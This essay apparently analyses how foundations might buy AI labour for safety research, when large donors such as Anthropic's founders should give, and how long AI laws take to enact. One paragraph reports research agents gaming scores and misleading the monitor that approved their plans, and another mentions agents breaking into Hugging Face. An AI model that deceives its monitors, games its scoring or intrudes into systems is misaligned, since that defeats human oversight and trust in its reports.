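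Buying more research doesn't necessarily help, because copies of one model may all make the same mistake. Suppose each of five tests has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is about 1 in 3,000. If they share the same blind spot, the chance is 1 in 5, however many tests are run. A funder could reduce this problem by buying from several companies and paying people to try different approaches, although Bowkis and colleagues note that human researchers share biases too.

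Chen and colleagues examined 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39, or 2.4 percent. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its plans. None of the cheating affected the methods the researchers reported. They caught it partly because the agents wrote down what they were doing, and they warn that an agent trying harder to avoid detection could tamper with the scoring.

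### Access to the best models

The companies also have to be willing to sell. A company with a large lead might keep its best system for its own research and release something only slightly better than its rivals' products. A foundation would then be using weaker AI to prepare defences against a stronger system.

Cotra guesses that the market will still be fairly open when crunch time begins. In 2025 the leading companies seemed to be within about a month of one another, and a company that held back its best model would lose customers to the next company. Investors would also object to the lost income.

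But the same lead could matter more as progress speeds up. If AI research were moving at ten times today's pace, a one-month lead would equal ten months of progress at today's pace. The leader would then have more room to be secretive, and might want to be. This gives funders a reason to buy early in the window and to negotiate access in advance.

### What AI labour might cost

Chen and colleagues estimate that running one of their agents costs about $4 an hour, while they paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At these rates, $1 billion would run about 28,500 agents continuously for a year or employ about 3,300 people full time. An hour of an agent's work isn't worth an hour of a researcher's, and the $4 doesn't include the chips for experiments. Still, the price of agents could rise a long way before human researchers became cheaper by the hour.

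The price of computing might well rise during crunch time. A company that rents chips to a foundation can't use them to build its next model, and in a race it may value that use very highly. Cotra suggests holding investments that would rise with the price of computing, such as shares in the chip maker Nvidia or other companies that benefit from AI.

Suppose a foundation has $1 billion, the price of AI labour rises tenfold and AI shares rise fivefold. If the foundation had kept everything in cash, it could buy as much labour as $100 million would have bought before. With half the money in AI shares, it would have $3 billion, enough to buy what $300 million would have bought before. With everything in shares, it could buy what $500 million would have bought. But if AI shares fell by 80 percent and the price of labour halved, the foundation could buy what $400 million used to buy if it held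 only shares, and what $1.2 billion used to buy if it held half in cash.

A foundation could go further and buy chips, then rent them out until it needed them. This would protect it against shortages as well as high prices. It would still need permission to run the best models on those chips, so Cotra thinks it might have to make agreements with the companies that own the models. Donors whose wealth is already in AI shares have some of this protection, and their greater risk may be having too much in one industry.

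### Deciding fast enough

A foundation with the money, the access and a good plan could still act too late. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually found a possible grant and persuaded a manager, who then persuaded someone more senior, through as many as four layers. Cotra didn't think anyone would trust a junior employee to start a billion-dollar purchase this way, and she didn't know what the right process would be. The host could imagine hesitating for a long time, for fear of spending $10 billion on a false alarm.

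Her experience shows that a foundation can move quickly in an emergency. After FTX collapsed in 2022, she made about 50 grants in roughly six weeks, though she had never made one before and couldn't look closely at any of them. Her later programme to fund tests of AI agents was much more careful. It gave out $25 million, so spending a billion dollars would take 40 programmes of that size.

The problem would be easier if AI had already taken over much of the foundation's own work. Cotra imagines an AI team with the equivalent of 1,000 staff instead of the 45 people it had at the time. That team could investigate many more options, and everyone at the foundation would have seen firsthand how capable AI had become. She worries more about a case in which AI is excellent at mathematics and technical safety research but still makes terrible mistakes in grantmaking. The foundation would then have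 to bet heavily on AI labour without having benefited from it in its own work.

She therefore wants foundations and the groups they fund to start practising now, by repeatedly testing whether AI can do their work and adopting it as soon as it helps. If AI becomes especially good at one kind of research, such as mathematics, funders should consider moving money towards that research. The results so far suggest some caution, because the shift could draw money away from important problems that are hard to score.

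Cotra also suggests counting spending on AI labour separately and asking whether its share is rising fast enough. For example, a foundation that spends 2 percent of its budget on AI labour and wants to reach 60 percent in six years would have to raise that share by about three-quarters each year. Increasing its spending gradually would let it learn about suppliers and prices, and from its mistakes, before it had to make a very large purchase.

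Some work shouldn't wait for AI labour. Stockpiles of vaccines and protective equipment take a long time to build, and AI may not help much. Political ideas also need time to spread. If the idea of a treaty to slow AI progress is still unknown at crunch time, officials may not think to ask an AI system to draft one.

### How much the companies will contribute

The AI companies will have far more AI labour than any foundation can buy. Cotra says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI increasingly to make later AI safe. She thinks this plan is most likely to fail because the companies don't move enough AI labour from building better AI to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 very capable researchers might assign only 100 to safety. That could be more than its human safety team, but far too few given how fast its systems were improving.

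The host, Rob Wiblin, wrote in his summary of the interview that none of the companies had committed to a particular share. A company that kept such a promise by moving half its AI labour to safety could fall behind a rival that didn't. An agreement among the companies might solve this, but Cotra expected it to run into competition law. A legal minimum would need regulators who could tell safety research from ordinary AI research, and she doubted governments had enough people with the technical knowledge. She would like companies to raise the share steadily as AI improves, so they don't have to make one enormous change under pressure. She also wants them to report how much of their human labour, AI labour and model training goes to safety.

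The value of a foundation's reserve depends heavily on what the companies do. Suppose the reserve can buy AI labour equivalent to 1,000 researchers. If a company has assigned the equivalent of 100 to safety, the reserve makes the total eleven times as large. If the company has assigned 50,000, the reserve adds 2 percent. The reserve is therefore worth most if the companies neglect safety in a race to build better AI, but that is also when they are least likely to sell their best models at a price the foundation can afford.

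## The 2026 dispute over whether large donors should wait

Very few AI safety donors had billions of dollars to hold back until AI companies became more valuable. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he and his six cofounders would give away 80 percent of their wealth. *Forbes* estimated each cofounder's fortune at about $3.7 billion at the time (Fore 2026, *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*), so the pledges were worth about $21 billion. In November Anthropic first sold shares to the public, at $83 each, which made the pledges worth $112 billion. Part of the rise had already happened by January, because the *Forbes* figure left out a funding round still under negotiation.

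In July the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Tom Davidson argued in a podcast from Forethought, which studies very fast AI progress, that large donors should give most of their money during an intelligence explosion. Manifund, a charity that passes donors' money on to other people's projects, replied in August with *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*. Manifund had seen a draft in which MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give about 5 percent of their budget before the end of 2029, and it thought the figure should be 30 to 50 percent.

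### The size of the AI fortunes

The founders' pledges are less than half of the Anthropic money that may go to charity. About half of the company's staff take part in a scheme for donating shares, and Anthropic adds one or three shares for each one they pledge. Anthropic has also put 5 percent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes the terms. The table values each part at $87.64 a share, the closing price on 23 November.

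| Source of money | Value | When it can move |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $118 billion | Some from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by staff | $21 billion | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's match for staff | $49 billion | Depends on the staff scheme |

The total is about $262 billion. At the opening price on 19 November it would have been about $333 billion, so these future donations lost roughly $70 billion in value in three trading days. Very little of the money is available yet. Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day (Dina 2026, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*), but most must wait until spring to sell or give away the rest.

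None of the Public Benefit Fund is reserved for AI safety. Anthropic has said the fund might support traditional charities or pay particular groups of people directly, for example in response to AI's effects on jobs. In November it separately pledged $50 million for charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, two groups that help poor and homeless people, and a toy programme. Anthropic has also committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work.

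The other very large donor is the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that holds a large stake in OpenAI. In Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, a public conversation held in July, Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, estimated that the foundation and Anthropic's donors together had perhaps $400 billion for all causes, about half of it at the foundation. That estimate may now be too low, because Anthropic's latest valuation at the time was $965 billion, and it was worth about $1.5 trillion at its listing. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged to give away $1 billion by the end of 2026, or about 0.5 percent of its estimated $200 billion.

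Estimates of the part that will go to AI safety are much smaller and less certain. Two rough estimates made before the listing are $100 billion, most of it from Anthropic, and $40 billion. AI safety nonprofits spend about $1 billion a year, which is 1 to 2.5 percent of those sums. Cook and Corlouer recommended spending at least 5 percent, based on their 2022 model, though donors can't spend shares that are still locked.

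Nobody knows how quickly the new donors will give. Berger thought 10 percent a year was possible. The political theorist Rob Reich, who spoke with him, said that wealthy people in earlier waves of philanthropy had given only about 1 to 1.5 percent a year. American private foundations must pay out 5 percent a year. For the $262 billion from Anthropic, Reich's upper figure would mean about $4 billion a year and Berger's would mean $26 billion.

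### The case for giving during the explosion

MacAskill and Davidson described their argument as early-stage research. They think a donor who takes transformative AI seriously can expect very high investment returns, plausibly 10 to 100 times the original sum, because the market doesn't seem to have priced in what AI will do.

Anthropic's growth shows that such gains are possible. The company was worth around $20 billion in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*, and has since become about 75 times as valuable, though its early investors gained less because it kept issuing new shares. Growing that much again would be much harder, since a further hundredfold rise would make Anthropic worth $150 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. When trading began, the analysts who recommended the shares had an average price target of about $116,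 only a third above the price on 23 November. Either investors are overlooking the bargain that MacAskill describes, or they have good reasons to doubt it.

MacAskill and Davidson also argue that hiring makes large sums hard to spend well today, and that AI systems able to fully replace human staff would remove that limit. They would use AI researchers to speed up biodefence, information security and interpretability, along with neglected subjects that need no laboratory, such as population ethics. They expect a period of "crazy philanthropic bargains", when AI has made intellectual work cheap but large institutions haven't adapted, so a quick-moving foundation could get far more for its money than it can now. They therefore think money will achieve most during the explosion, and they don't treat AGI as a deadline for spending it.

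The case for waiting depends much more on AI workers than on the stock market. In the three-period model, investment growth alone is no reason to save a larger share if returns to spending are logarithmic. Growth is a reason to save more only if returns to late spending diminish more slowly than that, which they might because of AI workers.

MacAskill doesn't want donors to stop giving now. He thinks today's good opportunities amount to hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and that the best early spending will often be whatever lets donors give faster and more effectively at the crucial time. He and Davidson also think the case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, probably because someone with $10,000 can look for one good project that larger funders have missed and doesn't have to worry about running out of places to spend it.

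They themselves worry that new money might crowd out the money a donor had saved, that heavy spending might attract people who only want the grants, and that a richer world might offer fewer good uses for philanthropy. MacAskill's most serious worry is that learning to give well on a large scale may take a series of real-world trials that no amount of AI labour can shorten. For example, a foundation that pays for a disease-monitoring network may have to wait for outbreaks to learn whether it works.

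### When everyone's savings grow

MacAskill had already considered the timing of donations in his paper *When should an effective altruist donate?* According to Harris's *Summary* of the paper, the questions he thought most important included how quickly other people are funding the best opportunities and how a donor's ability to find them will change. If AI makes good projects easier to find, that favours waiting. But if other donors are about to fund the best ones, it is better to give before they do.

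Manifund's main objection is that once those other donors start giving, a large donor's money will be a much smaller share of the total. Suppose a donor gives $1 billion this year, when everyone else together also gives $1 billion. The donor provides half of the total. If the donor instead invests the money and it grows tenfold, they will have $10 billion to give. But the future donors already hold AI shares, so their money will grow tenfold too. Manifund supposes that they would give $100 billion a year without this growth, and so $1 trillion a year with it. The donor's $10 billion would then be about 1 percent of the total. If a donor's impact equals their share of all giving, giving the $1 billion now achieves about fifty times as much as investing it to give later.

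This rule can't be literally right, because it means that donors as a group achieve no more with $1 trillion than with $2 billion. A better question is how much the donor's money adds to what the others would have achieved anyway. The answer depends on how results grow with total giving. The table compares several possibilities, treating the two periods as equally important. It also includes a smaller later total of $100 billion a year, which is what donors would give if they had $100 billion for AI safety today, it grew tenfold, and they then spent a tenth of it each year.

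| How results grow with total giving | Others later give $1 trillion a year | Others later give $100 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund's rule (impact equals share) | Now is 50 times better | Now is 5.5 times better |
| With the logarithm | Now is 70 times better | Now is 7 times better |
| With the square root | Now is 2.6 times better | Waiting is 1.2 times better |
| In direct proportion | Waiting is 10 times better | Waiting is 10 times better |

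Manifund's conclusion therefore holds without its odd assumption, as long as returns are roughly logarithmic. That seems about right for AI safety grants today. By one rough estimate, doubling the field's spending would about halve what an extra dollar achieves, as it would with logarithmic returns. The bottom row is closer to what MacAskill hopes AI workers will make possible. The advantage of giving now would disappear from the logarithm row of the right-hand column if the later period were seven times as important as the earlier one.

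Jeff Kaufman, who directs detection work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had made a similar argument in December 2025. As Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* summarises it, each dollar is worth more this year if a lot of money will reach the same charities next year. Suppose other people will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and a donor with $200,000 has already decided to give half of it now. Giving the other half now would raise this year's total by 9 percent, while keeping it until next year would raise that year's total by only 1 percent. Since most Anthropic shares are locked until spring, this reasoning still applies for a few more months.

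How crowded a field becomes depends on what the new donors want to fund. Transformer expects Anthropic's staff to favour safety testing, alignment research and practical governance proposals, and to give little to groups such as PauseAI, which wants to stop development of more powerful AI. METR refuses money from AI companies and their executives. A donor with no ties to the industry may therefore still be valuable to groups like PauseAI and METR in 2028, however much Anthropic's staff give. Berger expects the new donors to follow existing funders such as Coefficient Giving well under half the time, so money may be spread unevenly even among the fields they favour.

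The argument from crowding also gets weaker as more donors act on it. If all large donors spent half their money before 2030, the early years would become crowded and money would be scarcer later. A donor has the most reason to give early if everyone else plans to wait.

### How much donors could spend before 2030

If AI safety donors have $100 billion and apply MacAskill's 5 percent to all of it, they would spend $5 billion between August 2026 and the end of 2029. That is about $1.5 billion a year, one and a half times what the field spends now. Manifund's 30 to 50 percent would mean $9 billion to $15 billion a year. If donors have only $40 billion, MacAskill's figure gives about $600 million a year and Manifund's gives $3.5 billion to $6 billion.

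So a donor who accepts the larger estimate and agrees with MacAskill should still want the field to grow. Manifund's advice would require the field to become at least nine times as large within a few years, and with logarithmic returns an extra dollar would then achieve no more than a ninth of what it does now. Manifund's own suggestions show how hard this growth would be. It proposes giving $100 million to its own grantmaking programme, in which it has an interest, and buying Hampshire College, a struggling college in Massachusetts. It also mentions elections, which could absorb much larger sums. These proposals would spend money quickly, but it is hard to see how buying a college would reduce the risk from AI.

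A simpler argument supports spending somewhat faster. If donors' investments grow by 50 percent a year, about $2 billion set aside today would pay for eight years of AI safety work at the current rate. Donors with $40 billion or more could spend at several times that rate and still keep most of the fund. MacAskill's argument also relies on high returns but reaches the opposite conclusion, so high returns don't settle the dispute.

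Coefficient Giving is already speeding up its spending. It has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to causes including AI safety and global health, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. In July it raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion, partly because it expected much more money to follow. Berger advises other donors with cash to do the same. They can fill gaps before the new money arrives and help build organisations that can use it. The field could still save a good deal if they followed this advice, because donors who hold locked shares have to wait anyway.

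### Money that arrives too late

After Carol N (2026) posted Manifund's reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader quoted a much harsher critic, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI. Mowshowitz called MacAskill's position "bonkers". He argued that money spent late would achieve little, because by then people will be dead, will have lost control, or will be succeeding with plenty of money available and the best opportunities gone.

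The objection is strong against money spent after the outcome is settled, but MacAskill and Davidson want to spend during the explosion, when people might still be able to change the outcome. Whether donors could spend the money in time depends on how long that period lasts. Suppose a donor with $10 billion gives 5 percent early and the rest grows tenfold to $95 billion. Spending it all within a year would mean giving away about $260 million a day. Manifund adds that if AI is good enough to run a foundation, people may already have lost much of their influence, so handing AI hundreds of billions of dollars might amount to letting it take over.

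Mowshowitz also objects that buying AI shares speeds up AI development. This effect is probably small for Anthropic shares, because other investors would have bought them if a donor had not. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reported that about half of the institutions that asked for shares in the listing received none. An early investment in a company that struggled to raise money could speed up development much more.

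Carol N suggests that the two men have a deeper disagreement about how good the future would be if humanity survives. MacAskill thinks it could still fall far short of its potential, and that only a narrow range of outcomes comes close to the best. Suppose humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving, and the average surviving future is 10 percent as good as the best possible one. The expected value is then 8 percent of the best. Raising the chance of survival to 90 percent would bring it to 9 percent, while making surviving futures twice as good instead would bring it to 16 percent. Someone who thinks most surviving futures would be close to the best would care much more about survival.

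The narrow-target view favours waiting because work on survival has to succeed before a catastrophe, while some decisions about the quality of the future may come later. For example, societies might have to decide who owns resources in space, or how to treat digital minds that may be able to suffer. Donors will understand these decisions better closer to the time. But an early mistake could settle them in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse list AI-enabled autocracy and a race for resources in space among the problems people should start preparing for now. If a small group took power early in the intelligence explosion, a donor who had saved for the later decisions might have no way to influence them.

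An extreme version of late giving would be to buy control of distant galaxies after an intelligence explosion, if property rights still existed and galaxies could be bought. A rough assessment made before Anthropic's listing ranked this below extra AI safety grants today, even if the donor's share of the world's wealth grew a hundredfold. Buying galaxies could become more attractive once the better grants have been made.

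### Whether donors will keep their promises

Value drift is the gradual loss of the aims that led someone to save. In its filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic calls its founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the timing and recipients are undecided. Critics say that most signatories of the Giving Pledge, a similar promise by billionaires to give away most of their wealth, have not yet kept it. David Callahan, editor of *Inside Philanthropy*, told Transformer that very rich people often give little at first because they are busy, though he expects Anthropic's founders to follow through eventually.

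Value drift, the risk that a donor loses interest in giving, weakens the case for waiting less when investment returns are high. If a donor has a 5 percent chance of losing interest each year, there is an 81 percent chance that they will still want to give after four years. If the money grows tenfold in that time, the expected donation is still about eight times the original sum. With an ordinary return of 8.5 percent a year, it is only 1.13 times the original sum, so value drift removes most of the gain from waiting. The risk may also grow with the fortune, since someone with $20 billion has more tempting alternatives to giving than someone with $2 billion.

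Anthropic's founders could give away the full 80 percent they pledged, once the shares are unlocked, without losing control of the company, so keeping control is not a reason for them to delay. According to Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, a cofounder can give away 98 percent of their shares and still help decide how the founders' controlling vote is used.

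Donors can also bind themselves in advance. Many of Anthropic's staff may use a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that gives the donor a tax deduction immediately and lets them recommend grants later. Donors can't take the money back, but they can change their minds about the cause, and American law sets no date by which the fund must pay out. Berger has the impression that these funds pay out around 20 percent a year on average. Reich replied that some accounts sit untouched for a lifetime, which the published averages don't show.

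MacAskill and Davidson discuss a stronger commitment, in which a donor irrevocably gives the money to an independent foundation bound by a constitution. This prevents the donor from redirecting the money later, even after learning something important. A constitution written in 2026 that reserved all the money for interpretability could be badly out of date by 2030. It would be safer to fix the broad purpose and a final spending date, and leave the choice of projects to the foundation's staff.

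### What each side would have to show

MacAskill and Davidson would have to show that tens of billions of dollars of AI labour can produce useful work almost in proportion to its cost. So far, AI agents have done well mainly on problems with a clear score. A more convincing test would be to give agents a budget of, say, $100 million for a real biodefence or security programme and have independent experts judge the results. If the quality of the work did not fall as the budget grew, the case for a large reserve would be much stronger. Donors would also need good reason to expect that AI will be this capable for many months while people can still direct it.

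Manifund would have to find at least $9 billion a year in grants that are better than saving, or accept a lower percentage. It would help to know how well today's AI safety groups have used large budget increases, and how much of the benefit lasted. The crowding argument also depends on the later donors appearing. Once most staff shares unlock in spring 2027, it will be possible to see how much money leaves donor-advised funds and which causes receive it. If little of it reaches AI safety, a donor who kept a reserve will face far less competition than Manifund expects.

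## What has to be started early because it takes years

A donor can spend a large reserve within months, but laws and public bodies take years to establish, however much money is available. Work on them must start at least that many years before they are needed. Suppose a law takes four years from first draft to first enforcement, and crunch time may begin in two. To have the law in force by then, its supporters should have started two years ago. If they start today, and crunch time does begin in two years and lasts one, enforcement will start a year after it ends, though the law may still help with later dangers.

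Not knowing when crunch time will begin is a reason to start soon, because each year of delay can lower the chance of being ready. Suppose a law takes four years to prepare, and crunch time is equally likely to begin at any point between two and ten years from now. If work on the law starts today, it has a 75 percent chance of being ready, and each year of delay lowers that by 12.5 percentage points. If crunch time were certain to begin in nine years, the same people could wait five years and still be ready.

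Supporters can also shorten the lead time by finishing the drafting and the arguments about definitions in advance. If that work takes half of the four years, they will need only two more when a parliament becomes interested.

### How long recent AI laws and institutions took

The European Union's AI Act is the slowest recent example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021. According to the Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, it came into force on 1 August 2024, and enforcement against makers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, began on 2 August 2026. Duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, come later still. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the EU postponed the duties for such stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027.

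The table compares the Act with three other cases. The times are approximate.

| | First step counted | Formal creation | First duties, powers or results | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | Enforcement, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | Duties, December 2027 | 6 years 7 months |
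| EU AI Act, high-risk systems inside products | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | Duties, August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| UK AI Security Institute | Taskforce announced, April 2023 | November 2023 | First published test results, May 2024 | 1 year 1 month |
| New York's RAISE Act | Passed, June 2025 | Signed, December 2025 | First duties, January 2027 | 1 year 6 months |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Senate vote, May 2026 | Signed, July 2026 | Disclosure statements, January 2027; audits, January 2028 | 7 months; 1 year 7 months |

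The American times look shorter partly because they start from a vote, near the end of the legislative process. Starting from the bill's introduction would be misleading for Illinois. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), lawmakers introduced SB 315 in January 2025 as a change to a law on predatory lending, so that date doesn't show when work on the AI text began.

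The AI Act gave the makers of the most advanced models legal duties a year before the Commission could enforce them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, near the end of that year. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* reports that a European association of small technology companies complained that the break-in came just days before the Commission gained the power to fine model makers. Nobody knows whether earlier enforcement would have prevented it.

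Some of this delay was avoidable. Of the 63 months between the proposal and enforcement for general-purpose models, negotiation took about 39. The other 24 were a transition period that legislators chose, and they could choose a shorter one in an emergency. The EU has since amended the Act in about eight months, between November 2025 and July 2026. The amendment included a ban on AI systems that generate sexual deepfakes of people without their consent, which starts just over four months after the amendment came into force.

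The same amendment shows that the technical documents a law depends on have their own lead time. A law can be on the books for two years and still be unusable because those documents aren't finished. The EU postponed the high-risk duties to give officials more time to write the standards and guidelines that companies would need, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The postponement came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those duties would have begun.

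The United Kingdom moved much faster. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) reports that ministers announced a taskforce in April 2023, gave it £100 million and turned it into a permanent institute that November. The institute's first published results, in May 2024, covered five models. Now called the AI Security Institute, it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

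Britain could move quickly because it gave the institute little formal power. The institute isn't a regulator, isn't responsible for decisions to release models, and began with access that companies had pledged voluntarily. If a company stopped cooperating during crunch time, the institute could be left with nothing to test. A later government could also cut the budget without changing any law, since the founding paper made funding for the rest of the decade conditional on the institute showing that it still needed the money.

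New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and its final version on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). From January 2027, it will require large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Illinois governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Dougherty (2026). It requires similar frameworks and adds yearly independent audits, but neither requirement starts until 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the two laws and an earlier one in California as "substantially harmonized". New York and Illinois could reuse existing definitions, which probably saved time.

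### What MacAskill and Moorhouse would not leave to future AI

Some people would leave most of this work to future AI. They argue that today's laws won't matter if superintelligence turns out to be badly misaligned, and that if it is aligned, it can help people write better ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this reasoning for some problems, such as searching for new drugs by hand, which is less worthwhile if AI will soon do it far faster. They also see limited value in preparing for advanced nanotechnology, which they expect late in an intelligence explosion, though they would still like a few people to study it.

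They recommend preparing now if at least one of these conditions holds:

- The problem will arise before superintelligent AI can help with it.
- The opportunity to deal with it will close before that help arrives.
- Early work would bring the help sooner, make it better or give more people access to it.

An attempt by a small group to seize power meets the first condition. The group might need only AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or a company. After that, more capable AI could not easily restore the balance, because the group would control that AI too.

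The opportunity to shape how outer space is used may close early. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse expected governments to make major new agreements about its use by around 2027. The last significant agreement has lasted nearly 60 years with almost no changes, so rules that diplomats write soon could still determine who owns resources in space after an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention the rules governments are now making on autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones governments build later.

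Other opportunities close early because of human schedules. Politicians serve for years at a time, so voters may choose the people in charge during crunch time well before it begins. Procedures can also impose fixed delays. For example, the US drug regulator must announce advisory committee meetings at least 15 days ahead. The paper suggests this rule may be why a key meeting on a COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its trial results. An AI system that could analyse the trial in a minute would not have shortened the notice period.

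Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win the race to superintelligence. Suppose the United States and China each promise that, if they win, they will leave the other with 20 percent of the world's power and resources. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning everything would probably prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share, because the first part of an enormous fortune matters more than the rest. Once a country has won, it no longer has this reason to agree. But it might also have no reason to keep an earlier promise, so making such commitments credible would be very hard.

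The third condition covers more ordinary preparation. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that British and American civil servants in sensitive areas couldn't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Changing the purchasing and security rules now would let officials get good AI advice during an intelligence explosion, when even a few months' difference could matter.

The argument for starting early is most convincing where the delay comes from people having to meet, vote or learn. It is weaker where legislators have chosen a long timetable that they could shorten. The AI Act had both kinds of delay. A government that waited for crunch time might therefore be able to act in less than five years, but probably not in a few months unless it already had a draft and trained staff.

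### The case for waiting until more is known

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, companies, jobs and habits depend on it, and changing course is slow and expensive.

The AI Act ran into the first half of the Collingridge dilemma, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict early on. The 2021 proposal sorted AI mainly by its use, such as hiring or lending, and had no rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add rules for these models in the middle of negotiations. If the Commission had waited until early 2023, its proposal would have fitted the technology better, but if the legislative process had taken as long, enforcement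 would not have begun until 2028. Starting early gave legislators a bill they could add to, even though they had to rewrite part of it.

Economists use the term option value for the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. Suppose a parliament could pass a strict rule on very large AI models today. The main danger is equally likely to come from those models or from small, cheap ones. If it comes from the large models, the rule prevents 10 units of harm. If it comes from the small ones, the rule does 6 units of damage by burdening the wrong companies and occupying regulators who should be working on something else. Passing the rule today is therefore worth 2 units on average:

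½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2

If parliament waits two years, it will know where the danger lies and will pass the rule only if it fits. Because of the delay, the rule will then prevent 8 units of harm instead of 10. Waiting is worth 4 units:

½ × 8 + ½ × 0 = 4

The option value is the difference, 2 units. It shrinks if crunch time might begin during the two years and make a late rule useless. If the chance of that is 50 percent, waiting is worth only 2 units, the same as acting today.

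There is also a third choice. Parliament could pass the rule now and repeal it after two years if it turns out to be wrong. If prompt repeal reduces the damage from a wrong rule to 2 units, acting now is worth 4 units:

½ × 10 − ½ × 2 = 4

If the legislature is certain to repeal a bad rule, acting now is worth as much as waiting when there is no chance of an early crunch, and more when there is any chance. If there is only an even chance of repeal, the expected damage is 4 units and acting now is worth 3. Waiting is then better if the chance of an early crunch is below 25 percent.

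### How well early rules adapt

The American Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 aged badly. Police needed a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, but not to read an older one. Storage was expensive in 1986, and it seemed reasonable to treat a message left on a server for six months as abandoned. Twenty years later, people routinely kept their mail online. A federal appeals court ruled in 2010 that police needed a warrant regardless of the message's age. In 2016 the House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 for a bill to remove the distinction, but the Senate never passed it.

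The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, adapted much better. Governments agreed to it while scientists were still working out the cause of the ozone hole over Antarctica. At first it required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals, by the end of the century. But it also required expert assessments at least every four years. Members can vote to tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, and the decision binds all of them without a new round of ratification. In 1990 they decided to end the use of CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

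This success may be hard to repeat with AI. Only a limited number of companies made CFCs, and substitutes became available. A government that accepts a tighter limit on AI may believe it is giving up a military advantage. Still, an AI treaty could use the same method. The CFC treaty's members agreed in advance how new evidence could lead to a new limit, and they made that process easier than writing another treaty.

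Requiring regulators to review a rule is less effective than making the rule easy to change. Since 1977 the American Clean Air Act has required regulators to review their air-quality standards every five years. They set a limit for lead in 1978 and didn't change it for 30 years. In 2008, after an environmental group had gone to court to force a review, they cut the limit to a tenth of its old level. The five-year requirement did eventually help, because it gave the group grounds to sue.

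The new AI laws rely heavily on reviews. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new state office must report every year from January 2028 and may recommend changes to the law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a similar first report by 1 January 2029. In both states, the legislature would still have to pass any amendment. These clauses are too new to know whether they will work.

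Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that may need to change soon. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, a developer could match a model at today's threshold with a ninth of the computing in two years and about an eightieth in four. The laws would still cover the largest new models, but a company could train a model as capable as the ones that worried lawmakers in 2026 while staying well below the threshold. The AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10²⁵ to identify the models with the greatest risks, is closer to the Montreal method because the Commission can change the figure unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

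Legislatures have already revised AI laws quickly. The RAISE Act, as signed in December 2025, covered developers based on computing costs. Lawmakers had already agreed to replace this test with one based on $500 million in yearly revenue and to lower the penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* (2025). The final version followed 14 weeks later, before the law had applied to anyone. Together with the eight-month amendment in Europe, this suggests that when governments want to revise an AI law, the chance that they will can be well above 50%.

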